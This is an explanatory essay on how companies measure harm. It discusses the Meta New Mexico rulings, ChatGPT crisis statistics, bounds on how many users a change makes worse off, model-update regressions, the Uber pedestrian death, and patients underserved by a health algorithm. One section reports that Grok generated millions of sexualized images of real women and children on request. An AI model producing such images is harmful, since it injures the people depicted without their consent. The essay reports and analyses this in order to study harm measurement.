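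The jury based the $375 million penalty on a count of people, which is relevant to anyone choosing a denominator. According to the instruction quoted in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico used the platform because they hadn't been properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. They found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. New Mexico had an average of about 180,000 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 between 2018 and 2024.

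A different New Mexico jury counted potential exposures instead, in a case over what Meta told Facebook users about data privacy, hate speech and misinformation. It multiplied 26 misleading statements by their potential audience and found more than 43 million violations, and in October a judge set the penalty at $25 billion. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, report that legal experts consider the count vulnerable on appeal because it includes people who may never have seen the statements.

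The second phase of the child safety case was tried without a jury. On 6 August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms had substantially contributed to a public nuisance (harm to the community at large) through their effects on young people's mental health and the sexual exploitation of children. He ordered Meta to change the platforms and pay $567 million. The money is for a fund to address the harm and is in addition to the jury's penalty (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*), although Education Week (2026) calls it a fine.

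Meta's experts testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. The judge thought their analysis too restrictive and relied on the evidence as a whole, including surveys, public health data and testimony from people who treat and teach children in New Mexico. He also accepted that Meta's services have value and that other platforms share the responsibility.

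Three of the judge's findings, numbered 62 to 64, deal with the enforcement reports:

- Finding 62 holds that the reports are insufficient to disclose the risks to young users, or to correct what Meta had misrepresented about its platforms.
- Finding 63 concerns access. Meta's home page has no direct link to the section that holds the reports. In the app, a user has to open a menu, then the help page, then the community guidelines. Nobody sees the reports when signing up.
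- Finding 64 relies on Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, who testified that the reports assess Meta's "own compliance with its own ability to detect problems". For teenagers, he said, they are not a sufficient guide to how often users really encounter suicide content, eating disorder content or sexual exploitation.

Lubin's description fits a count of removed posts better than a prevalence estimate, because reviewers who label a random sample of views can find violations that the filters missed. But the estimate still covers only what Meta's rules forbid and its reviewers recognise, so his conclusion about teenagers holds. None of the three findings shows that the prevalence figures were false, but a company's accurate statistics can still leave parents with a mistaken idea of the risk.

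An average over all users would mislead parents even if it covered every kind of harm. In a June 2023 presentation, Meta's researchers wrote that "teens have worse integrity experiences than adults". Meta uses "integrity" to refer to its work against abuse and rule-breaking.

Meta said in March that it would appeal the jury's verdict. In August it confirmed that it also planned to appeal the nuisance ruling (Aktan, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 Mn to US for 'public nuisance'*). A higher court could still overturn either decision.

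### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

AI developers face the same choice between counting content and counting people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) does both. It estimates what share of ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week and what share of messages contain such signs. It also reports how often the model's answers complied with OpenAI's guidelines in tests before and after an update to GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the percentages into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

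| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week | Compliant test answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 27%, 92% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 77%, 91% |
| Possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 50%, 97% |

The same person can appear in more than one row. The shares of messages are three to seven times smaller than the shares of users, even though the message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs. Readers could not have worked out how many people were involved from a rate per message alone. OpenAI also published the share of users, so its figures are more informative on this point than prevalence, the rate per view that platforms publish.

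These estimates are also uncertain, as OpenAI emphasises, because small detection errors can greatly distort the count when the condition is rare. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 users are really planning suicide. If the detector finds eight of them and wrongly flags seven others, the count will be 15 in 10,000, which is OpenAI's figure. Nearly half of the flags would be false alarms, and two people in danger would be missed.

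The compliance scores need similar care because, like prevalence, they measure performance against the company's own policy. Mental health professionals reviewed that policy, which makes it more credible. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 answers from different models, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But the experts agreed on only 71% to 77% of judgements, so a score of 91% can't mean that 91% of answers would satisfy every clinician.

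The 9% failure rate on suicide-related test answers can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people ChatGPT fails each week, because OpenAI deliberately filled the tests with hard cases and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. For real conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI estimates that non-compliant answers fell by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate they fell from. Someone who has to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable needs the rate itself. If 10% of answers were bad before, 3.5% are bad now, which would mean 42,000 bad answers a week if each of the 1.2 million people received one answer. If 2% were bad before, the number would be 8,400.

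None of these numbers measures what happened to the users. People think about suicide with or without chatbots, so the 1.2 million figure is not a count of people ChatGPT harmed, and it could rise because more people in distress turn to ChatGPT for help. OpenAI has since released newer models and cautioned that later measurements might not be directly comparable with these, so anyone reporting a lower rate would also need to explain what had changed in the method.

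OpenAI could measure outcomes more directly by asking people afterwards. Béjar's team found that the best measure of a support tool was the question "Did you get help with what you needed?" OpenAI could ask users that question a day or a week after a difficult conversation and compare the answers across model versions, as Instagram did with its control group. It couldn't ethically withhold a proven safeguard from suicidal users for a comparison, but it could release a new one in stages. The people harmed most would be the least likely to reply, so counting them would also require records from outside ChatGPT, such as hospital admissions.

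## Finding the people an average hides

A company that asks its users about harm can still miss people it has made worse off, because it usually reports the answers as an average. Suppose the video company surveys the users in an A/B test. It finds that 90% of those on the old recommender had a good week, meaning one without a bad experience in the app, compared with 92% of those on the new one. The company could truthfully announce that the new recommender is safer on average. But as many as 8% of users, or 800,000 people, could be having bad weeks they would not have had with the old recommender.

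### Two results for every user

Statisticians explain this with potential outcomes. Each user has two possible results for a given week, one under the old recommender and one under the new. The difference between them is the effect of the change on that user. Nobody can observe this difference, because each user gets only one version that week. An A/B test shows the average effect but not who gained and who lost.

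With two possible results there are four kinds of user, and the survey figures allow very different mixtures of them:

| Kind of user | If the change hurts as few as possible | If it hurts as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Good week under both versions | 90% | 82% |
| Good week only under the old version | 0% | 8% |
| Good week only under the new version | 2% | 10% |
| Bad week under both versions | 8% | 0% |

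In both columns, 90% have a good week under the old version and 92% under the new one, so the A/B test would give the same result.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the share of people who do well only under the old version the fraction negatively affected. If p₀ is the share who do well under the old version and p₁ the share who do well under the new one, then

the larger of 0 and p₀ − p₁ ≤ fraction negatively affected ≤ the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁

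The lower bound holds because the share doing well can't fall by more than the share of people who lost. The upper bound holds because anyone who lost does well under the old version and badly under the new one, so the losers can't outnumber either group. For the video company, the bounds are 0 and 8%.

Kallus proves that the bounds are sharp, meaning every value between them fits the data equally well. Even testing a billion users would leave the range at 0 to 8%. An experiment can determine the exact share only if, within every group the company can tell apart, one of the two versions gives everyone the same result.

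The upper bound is not an estimate, and some of the users it counts were just unlucky. Suppose the new recommender cuts every user's chance of a bad week from 10% to 8%, and chance alone decides who has one. Then 0.9 × 0.08, or 7.2% of users, would have had a good week under the old version and a bad one under the new, even though the new version lowers everyone's risk. Whether those users count as harmed depends on how a guarantee defines harm.

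### What the company knows about its users

A company can narrow the bounds with covariates, which are facts it recorded about people before the test, such as their age. It calculates the bounds for each group separately and then adds them up in proportion to the size of the groups. Suppose the survey results break down like this:

| Group | Share of users | Good weeks, old version | Good weeks, new version | Share of the group made worse off |
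|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 10% | 45% | 29% | 16% to 45% |
| Adults | 90% | 95% | 99% | 0% to 1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 90% | 92% | 1.6% to 5.4% |

The overall averages are the same as before, but the company now knows that the new recommender makes between 160,000 and 540,000 users worse off. The lower figure can't be due to luck, because it comes from a group whose chance of a good week fell.

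The range narrows as the covariates better predict people's results. In a simulation by Kallus, more informative covariates shrank it from 0–50% to a single value of 25%.

Kallus also applied the method to an experiment on unemployed people in France, which compared standard benefits with counselling from either a public agency or private firms. The outcome was whether people found work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling would have slightly raised employment on average. Without covariates, the data were compatible with nobody losing from this move. When Kallus included covariates, the lower bound on the share of people who would lose rose above zero, as did the bottom of its confidence interval. Some people would therefore have found work with private counselling but not with public counselling. Some would also have lost out by moving from standard benefits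 to either kind of counselling. Kallus obtained these results even though the covariates were not very informative.

These bounds describe only the people in the experiment, so they leave out third parties such as the boy in the clip.

### The worst-affected tenth

The fraction negatively affected measures how many people lose, but not how much each one loses. In a companion paper, *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022), Kallus proposes looking at the average effect on the worst-affected share of people, such as the worst-affected tenth. In the video company's case, the average user gains 0.02 good weeks per week. If the losers make up 1.6% to 5.4% of all users, the worst-affected tenth lose an average of 0.16 to 0.54 good weeks each.

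It might seem easier to compare the worst-off tenth of users under the old version with the worst-off tenth under the new one. But these may be different people. Suppose users rate their wellbeing on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, the ratings follow a bell curve under both versions, and the new version raises the average by 0.1. Every part of the distribution, including the bottom tenth, then looks 0.1 better. In an example of this kind, Kallus shows that

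average effect on the worst-affected tenth = average gain − 1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. If ρ is 1, everyone gains 0.1. If ρ is 0, the worst-affected tenth lose 2.37 on average, which is more than two standard deviations. An A/B test can't distinguish these cases, because it measures only one of the two outcomes for each person.

The company can also use covariates to predict the effect on each user, sort users by that prediction and average the lowest tenth. The true worst-affected tenth must do at least as badly as this, so a negative average proves that the change hurts a tenth of users on average. If the average is positive, the company can rule out harm only with an assumption about how far the effect on a person can fall below the prediction. Using the French job-search data, Kallus found that a small average benefit came with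 losses for a substantial group of people.

### Answers that get worse when a model improves

An AI model's answers are easier to compare than people's weeks, because testers can put the same question to both versions. A negative flip is a question that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips, so a developer that claims "no regression" because average accuracy rose has shown only that positive flips outnumber negative ones.

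Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured negative flips in image recognition, which are cases the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. They compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting values. Each was right on 78.3% of images, but they differed on 10.4%, so replacing one with the other would cause about 5.2% negative flips with no change in average accuracy. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same problem in language tasks. Updates caused at least 1.98% negative flips, while the average gain in accuracy was 1.4%. In one case, a larger model gained 0.35 points of accuracy but produced 2.82% negative flips.

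Newer language models also miss questions that their predecessors answered correctly. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested two versions of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The newer version scored 2.1 points higher, yet it missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that the older version had answered correctly. That is 29.3% of the older version's correct answers, or 12.2% of all questions, so flip rates from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

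A model may answer the same question differently each time, so some flips are noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked every question ten times and counted only changes too large to attribute to measurement error. Asking each question only once missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were unreliable. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as worse only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

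| Study | Update | Test | Change in average (points) | Questions that got better | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioli | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Four academic subjects | +1.6 | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Cacioli | Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Four academic subjects | +2.8 | 15.3% | 12.7% |
| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
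| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |

Xu and Wu's results are the most reliable of these. When they shuffled the version labels, they almost never detected a change. Cacioli's count of worsened Qwen questions, by contrast, was within the range that shuffling could produce. But Xu and Wu chose tests that the models passed only some of the time, so their shares don't describe ordinary use.

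Developers can count flips on dangerous questions the same way they can on olympiad problems. When compliance in OpenAI's suicide-related tests rose from 77% to 91%, between 0% and 9% of the answers could have gone from compliant to non-compliant, if both versions answered the same questions. Unlike the video company, which can only calculate bounds, OpenAI can compare the answers pair by pair and publish the exact number.

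It would also have to keep the grader fixed, because the language models that grade such tests change between versions too. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models judge how well passages of text answered search queries. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini under the same instructions, exact agreement with human judges on one dataset fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. A developer that upgrades its grader should use the new one to regrade the old model's answers before comparing scores.

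### Must every change leave someone worse off?

An engineer could fairly object that a rule against making anyone worse off would stop all progress, because no useful change to a system with millions of users leaves every one of them unharmed. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer can always achieve zero negative flips by copying the old model, but then nothing improves. The rule would also sacrifice people who do badly now to protect those who do well, and it would protect people who have no fair complaint, such as a fraudster whose scam advert Meta removes.

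A company also couldn't prove that it had kept such a rule, because the upper bound on the fraction of people negatively affected is zero only if, in every group, either everyone does badly under the old version or everyone does well under the new one.

But the number of losers also depends on how the company makes the change. Yan and colleagues trained a new image model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one classified correctly. This cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. The video company could do better by leaving teenagers on the old recommender and moving only adults to the new one. The share of good weeks would rise to 93.6%, compared with 92% if everyone switched, and at most 0.9% of users would be worse off. Kallus notes that practical, ethical or reputational concerns often rule out tailoring a system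 to every recorded characteristic, but a company can't claim that losses were unavoidable if it never looked for the people who lost.

### Three weaker promises

A company could promise instead that no group will be worse off on average. This would have stopped the video company from moving teenagers to the new recommender. Checking each group separately would also reveal losses in particular subjects when a model changes. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 got worse at physics while improving in economics, law and psychology, and that Qwen 3 got worse at law but improved in the other three subjects.

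A group average can still hide losses within the group. If half of a group have a good week under each version, the change may affect no one, or it may help one half and hurt the other. The company also can't check groups it has never recorded, and small groups give uncertain results. In Xu and Wu's data, GPT-5.5 scored 3.2 points lower than GPT-5.4 on medicine, although its overall knowledge score was 2.3 points higher. The data included only 57 medical questions, so the drop may not hold for medicine in general.

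Checking many groups also takes many users. The video company would need about 31,000 teenagers on each version for a non-inferiority test to rule out a one-point fall in good weeks among them. That is three times as many teenagers as a trial on 1% of users includes. And if the company looks for significant harm in 20 independent groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, a harmless change will set off at least one alarm 64% of the time.

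A company could also promise to cap the share of people made worse off. For a model's answers, developers can check this directly by counting negative flips. Xie and colleagues first wrote "no negative flips" as a condition on training, then relaxed it to a cap because they expected zero to be too hard to ensure. For people, the company knows only upper and lower bounds on that share. If the lower bound is above the cap, the company has broken its promise, and if the upper bound is below the cap, it has kept it. With a cap of 5%, the video company couldn't tell whether it had kept its promise, because its range of 1.6% to 5.4% includes the cap.

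A cap on the share of people made worse off is easier to verify for rare harms, because that share can't exceed the share who come to harm under the new version. If the new recommender leads no more than 1 in 10,000 teenagers a month to self-harm content, then at most 1 in 10,000 are led to it who would have avoided it under the old one. The company can therefore meet the cap by limiting total harm under the new version, which it can check without knowing what would have happened to each person under the old one. However, a cap gives a rude comment the same weight as a serious injury unless the company sets separate caps by severity or also limits the average loss of the worst-affected tenth.

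The company could also promise to compensate the people who lose. An average gain shows at most that the winners could afford to pay the losers, which doesn't help the losers unless somebody pays them. But as Kallus explains, a company can't establish which individuals a change has harmed, for the same reason that it can't count them exactly. Under the new recommender, 71% of teenagers have a bad week, but only 16% to 45% of all teenagers have a bad week that would have been good under the old version. The company could pay everyone who has a bad week, including many whom the change didn't affect, or pay a smaller amount to all teenagers.

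If a guarantee pays only those who make a claim, it will miss people who don't know that the recommender caused their problem. Claims work better when the loss leaves a record, as when a platform wrongly bans an advertiser or a scam victim has a bank statement. A company can also learn from claims about harms it never thought to measure. But people can claim only after they have been harmed, and money can't undo the worst harms.

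## Counting people who never use the system

Every estimate the video company has made so far, including its bounds on how many people a change makes worse off, starts from a list of its users. The boy whose classmates posted a clip of him has no account, so he isn't on that list, and the company has no age, viewing history or survey answers for him. An A/B test assigns him to neither group. He never installed the app, so his distress doesn't lower retention. He also never accepted the terms of service, which usually explain how a user can complain or appeal.

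The company has data about him, since his face is in the clip and his name may be in the comments, but it stores it all under other people's accounts.

### Harm that crosses between test groups

An ordinary A/B test assumes that each person's result depends only on the version that person receives. Statisticians call it interference when one person's version changes another's result. Interference can hide harm to users as well as to outsiders.

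Suppose the new recommender is better at spreading clips of classmates. A pupil's chance of being humiliated by such a clip in a given month is

1% + 1% × s

where s is the share of schoolmates who have the new recommender. The pupil's own version makes no difference, and neither does having the app at all. If the company gives the new version to a random half of users, s is about 0.5 for everyone, and 1.5% of pupils in each group suffer. The test finds no effect, yet releasing the new version to everyone would double the original risk.

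The company could instead assign whole schools to one version or the other, in a group-randomised (or cluster-randomised) test:

| What the company randomises | Harmed, old version | Harmed, new version | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users | 1.5% | 1.5% | None |
| Whole schools | 1% | 2% | +1 point |

If the schools then survey all their pupils, and not just those with accounts, the results will include the boy.

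This kind of test needs many more pupils, because pupils at the same school have a lot in common. With 500 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.02 between schoolmates' results, the company needs 1 + 499 × 0.02, or about 11, times as many. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, it would need about 2,300 pupils per version if their results were independent, but about 25,000, or 51 schools, with this correlation.

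Companies can also randomise by city or region and compare hospital admissions or police reports, which cover residents whether or not they use the product. But group-randomised tests miss effects that spread from one group to another. A pupil has friends at other schools, and an image made in one city can reach another within minutes. For grave harms, it would also be wrong to expose half the country to measure the damage.

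### Patients whose illness cost too little

Some third parties are already in the deployer's data. US health systems use commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. The software scores patients for staff, and the patients don't operate it themselves. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used example of this type of software, which affects millions of people.

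The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care well. Although sicker people usually cost more, cost understated Black patients' needs. They had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

Imagine two equally ill patients. One sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. A perfect predictor of cost will rank the first above the second. Better data or a larger model would only reproduce the gap more precisely.

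Black patients made up 17.7% of those who received extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%. They also worked with the algorithm's maker to change what it predicted. Having it predict an index that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients at the same score, by 84%.

The scores predicted cost accurately, as promised, which mattered to whoever paid the bills. A health system could have exposed the problem by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score, using medical records it already had.

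### A pedestrian in front of a test car

Uber's self-driving unit had no records on Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

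- At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- Over the next four seconds, the software switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out where she was going. Its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.
- At 1.2 seconds, it recognised an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, without alerting the operator in the driver's seat.
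- At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. By then it couldn't avoid her within its braking limits, and the design ruled out braking hard just to soften a collision.

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber told investigators it had added the one-second delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the operator was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash.

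The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which she may have made because drugs had impaired her judgement.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

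Some press reports suggested that Uber had turned off hard braking in its self-driving cars to give passengers a smoother ride. Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. In November 2017, a product document allowed one "bad experience" per ride in a demonstration planned for the end of the year. According to Anand, in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, Uber used this term for hard braking, jerking or anything else that might startle passengers. Two days after the document went out, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. Matousek and Bort, in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, report that the motive was partly to impress the new chief executive with a ride.

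The email itself gave a different reason, that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other road users if the operator didn't take over in time. Uber gave the investigators a similar explanation. The comfort target was real and the timing is suggestive, but this doesn't prove that the target was the reason. Comfort and safety are also hard to separate as motives, since an emergency stop for a shadow is both unpleasant and dangerous.

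Even if Uber had kept its promise of one bad experience per ride, that would have protected only the people in the car. Passengers may have a smooth ride until the car hits a pedestrian it didn't brake for.

Uber also measured harm. It counted "harmful" incidents, which might have injured someone, and "critical" interventions. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* describes critical interventions as cases where the car would have caused harm, or more than $5,000 of damage, if the driver hadn't stepped in. In early 2017, the average distance between critical interventions varied from 50 to 196 miles.

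Those figures came from drives on which an attentive operator could prevent the crash. It would have been more revealing to measure how often, and at what speed, a car driven by the software without human intervention hits a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber could have measured this on a track with a dummy. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to expect jaywalkers.

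### People in the pictures

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. From late December 2025, X users asked it to alter photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in sexual poses.

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) conservatively estimates that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, analysed a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million images of men, women and children (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

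The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the nonprofit estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. A third group, AI Forensics, used a broader category and reported in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 53% of images contained people in minimal attire.

These percentages differ mainly because the definitions do. The percentages describe what the images show, not whether the people in them were real or had agreed. A smaller study comes closer to measuring the harm. The Guardian reports that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. None of these figures is a count of victims, because the same person may appear in many images.

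Some requests were replies to pictures that women had posted of themselves on X. Those women had accounts, but they were third parties to the image tool because someone else was using it. If X had tested the tool on a random half of its users, women in both halves would have been equally exposed to it, so comparing the halves could have missed the harm.

In early January, X's safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune (2026), in *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*). This promise of punishment may deter some people, but it takes effect only after an image exists, and it doesn't cover how many images the tool will make. Grok's own account admitted "lapses in safeguards" in a post (Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*).

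X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Five months later, an investigation found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform, despite xAI's pledges to improve (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026).

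A useful harm measure would be the number of real people whom Grok depicts sexually without their consent. Software can't tell from a photograph whether the person consented, but xAI could have tested Grok before release with clothed photographs supplied by adult volunteers. Testers could have recorded how often Grok obeyed requests to undress the volunteers. After release, a complaint form open to people without an X account would have reached some victims, but not those who never learned that the images existed.

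Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X in January that carries a maximum penalty of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which covers systemic risks from large platforms. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools also took effect at the start of December. A promise of "no worse than now" would allow the existing level of abuse to continue, which a ban does not. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of the ones it had.

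### Work passed on to police and schools

A system can also harm institutions by creating work for them. In the New Mexico case against Meta, the First Judicial District Court heard from police and teachers who deal with the effects of the company's platforms.

When Meta detects suspected child sexual exploitation, it sends a report called a CyberTip to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and these reports reach the police. The commander of the state's unit for internet crimes against children testified that most of Meta's tips were "junk". About 75% required a warrant before officers could open them, because nobody at Meta had looked at the material first. That rate was higher than for any other platform.

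A company that forwards everything its software flags looks diligent if it is judged by the number of reports it sends. Suppose it sends 1,000 reports, of which 750 need a warrant and 400 are usable. If each warrant takes two hours, police spend 1,500 hours on warrants, or 3.75 hours per usable report. Now suppose the company doubles its reports by lowering the software's threshold, and only 100 of the extra 1,000 are usable. If the same share need warrants, police spend 6 hours per usable report. Measuring police hours per usable report would reveal this increase, which a count of reports would hide.

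The judge ordered Meta to have a person review every report of new child abuse images from New Mexico before sending it. Meta could have reduced the number of reports to review by looking for fewer images, but the judge made that much harder by also requiring it to improve its detection rate by at least 5% over five years.

Educators described a different burden. A former elementary school principal testified that she spent a disproportionate part of her day reporting problems to Instagram when she should have been in classrooms or supervising lunch. An assistant principal described a sexually exploited pupil who hid in the bathroom instead of going to class. A state education official said every superintendent in New Mexico has called social media a problem in their schools.

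This testimony is good evidence that the burden exists but poor evidence of its size. The judge found Meta's platforms "uniquely responsible" for social media's negative impact on schools, partly because staff named Instagram more often than other apps. But he also found that others contributed to the wider crisis, and that criminals mainly use Snapchat to blackmail children with sexual images. Neither usage figures nor the share of views that go to content breaking Meta's rules includes teachers' time. Recording the staff hours lost to each app per 1,000 pupils would show how much of the burden comes from Instagram.

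Meta essentially argued that the shortage of police resources was an independent cause of the exploitation. The judge rejected this, holding that Meta can't "outsource the consequences" of its platforms' problems to public agencies and then blame them for failing to cope. Meta has a duty to prevent burdens on those agencies, or to minimise them where it can't. He compared Meta to a shop or other physical business, which can be liable for repeated lawbreaking that results from its operation.

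### Does this make liability boundless?

A deployer might object that everyone is affected by everything. If the boy in the clip counts, so does his mother, who misses work to look after him, and so does her employer, who loses a customer as a result. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the classic warning against such liability in a 1931 case about careless auditors, describing it as liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

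Courts have long used two tests to limit liability. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the deployer's position would have expected this kind of harm to this kind of person. It is proximate if the link between the conduct and the harm is close enough. The harm to the boy passes both tests fairly easily, because teenagers film each other and the recommender itself spread the clip. Any harm to his mother's employer almost certainly fails the proximity test.

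A deployer can foresee harm without knowing who the victim will be. Uber couldn't have known it would be Herzberg, but the NTSB concluded that the company should have anticipated people crossing away from crosswalks. Harm can also be foreseeable when it results from someone else's misuse. The New Mexico judge said it was reasonable to expect that teenagers and others would use Meta's chatbots maliciously or mischievously. The same reasoning would weaken a defence that blamed only the users who gave Grok its instructions.

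The New Mexico ruling also shows how a court can set limits. The judge required a significant causal link, and he exempted WhatsApp because it doesn't recommend strangers or content to teenagers. He cut the state's proposed 15-year programme to five years, refused to make Meta pay for new hospitals or clinics, and reduced the bill because other companies shared responsibility. He noted that a private person who seeks damages for a public nuisance must have suffered a different kind of harm than the general public did.

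These limits are imprecise, and another court could draw them elsewhere. The judge also held that Meta must take New Mexico's teenagers as it finds them, including those whose poverty or earlier abuse makes them more vulnerable, and that other causes of poor mental health don't excuse the company.

The video company could publish how many non-users ask it to remove clips of themselves without accepting that it owes each of them money. Its lawyers may still advise against collecting the figure, since a plaintiff could use it in court, as New Mexico used Meta's internal research. But not knowing the figure gives limited protection where a company can be liable for harm it should have foreseen, and without the figure the company can't show that it harmed only a few non-users.

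## Writing a guarantee for the people affected

If a deployer starts from numbers it already collects, its guarantee will protect users at best, because those numbers leave out people like the boy in the clip. It should start from the people instead:

1. List everyone the system affects.
2. Name the harm in terms those people would recognise.
3. Choose what to compare the system with.
4. Choose the quantifier, such as an average, each group or each person.
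5. Set the limit and the probability of failure.
6. State the assumptions.
7. Name the checker and the remedy.

### People and harms

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) gives such a list for an imagined robo-taxi service. The list includes passengers, pedestrians, local residents, human taxi drivers, the workers who build the cars, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. For each group, the paper records what it gains, what risks it bears and how the system constrains its members' control over their own lives. This makes it easy to spot any group that bears a risk and gains nothing, as the boy does on the video app's list.

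The next step is to describe each harm as the person affected would. A teenager might say that the app kept showing her self-harm videos she hadn't looked for, rather than complain of "policy-violating views". The company's definition, ten or more unsought videos in a month, makes that complaint countable. The company can test the definition by interviewing teenagers who say this happened to them. If many of them saw only three or four videos, the threshold of ten is too high. The boy's complaint is that strangers watched a clip he never agreed to. The company can measure this by counting views from people who don't follow the person who posted it.

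### Harm compared with what?

Most philosophers who define harm compare what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. They choose a default action and calculate

harm = average of the larger of 0 and (result under the default − actual result)

Because the formula ignores gains, one person's benefit can't cancel another's loss.

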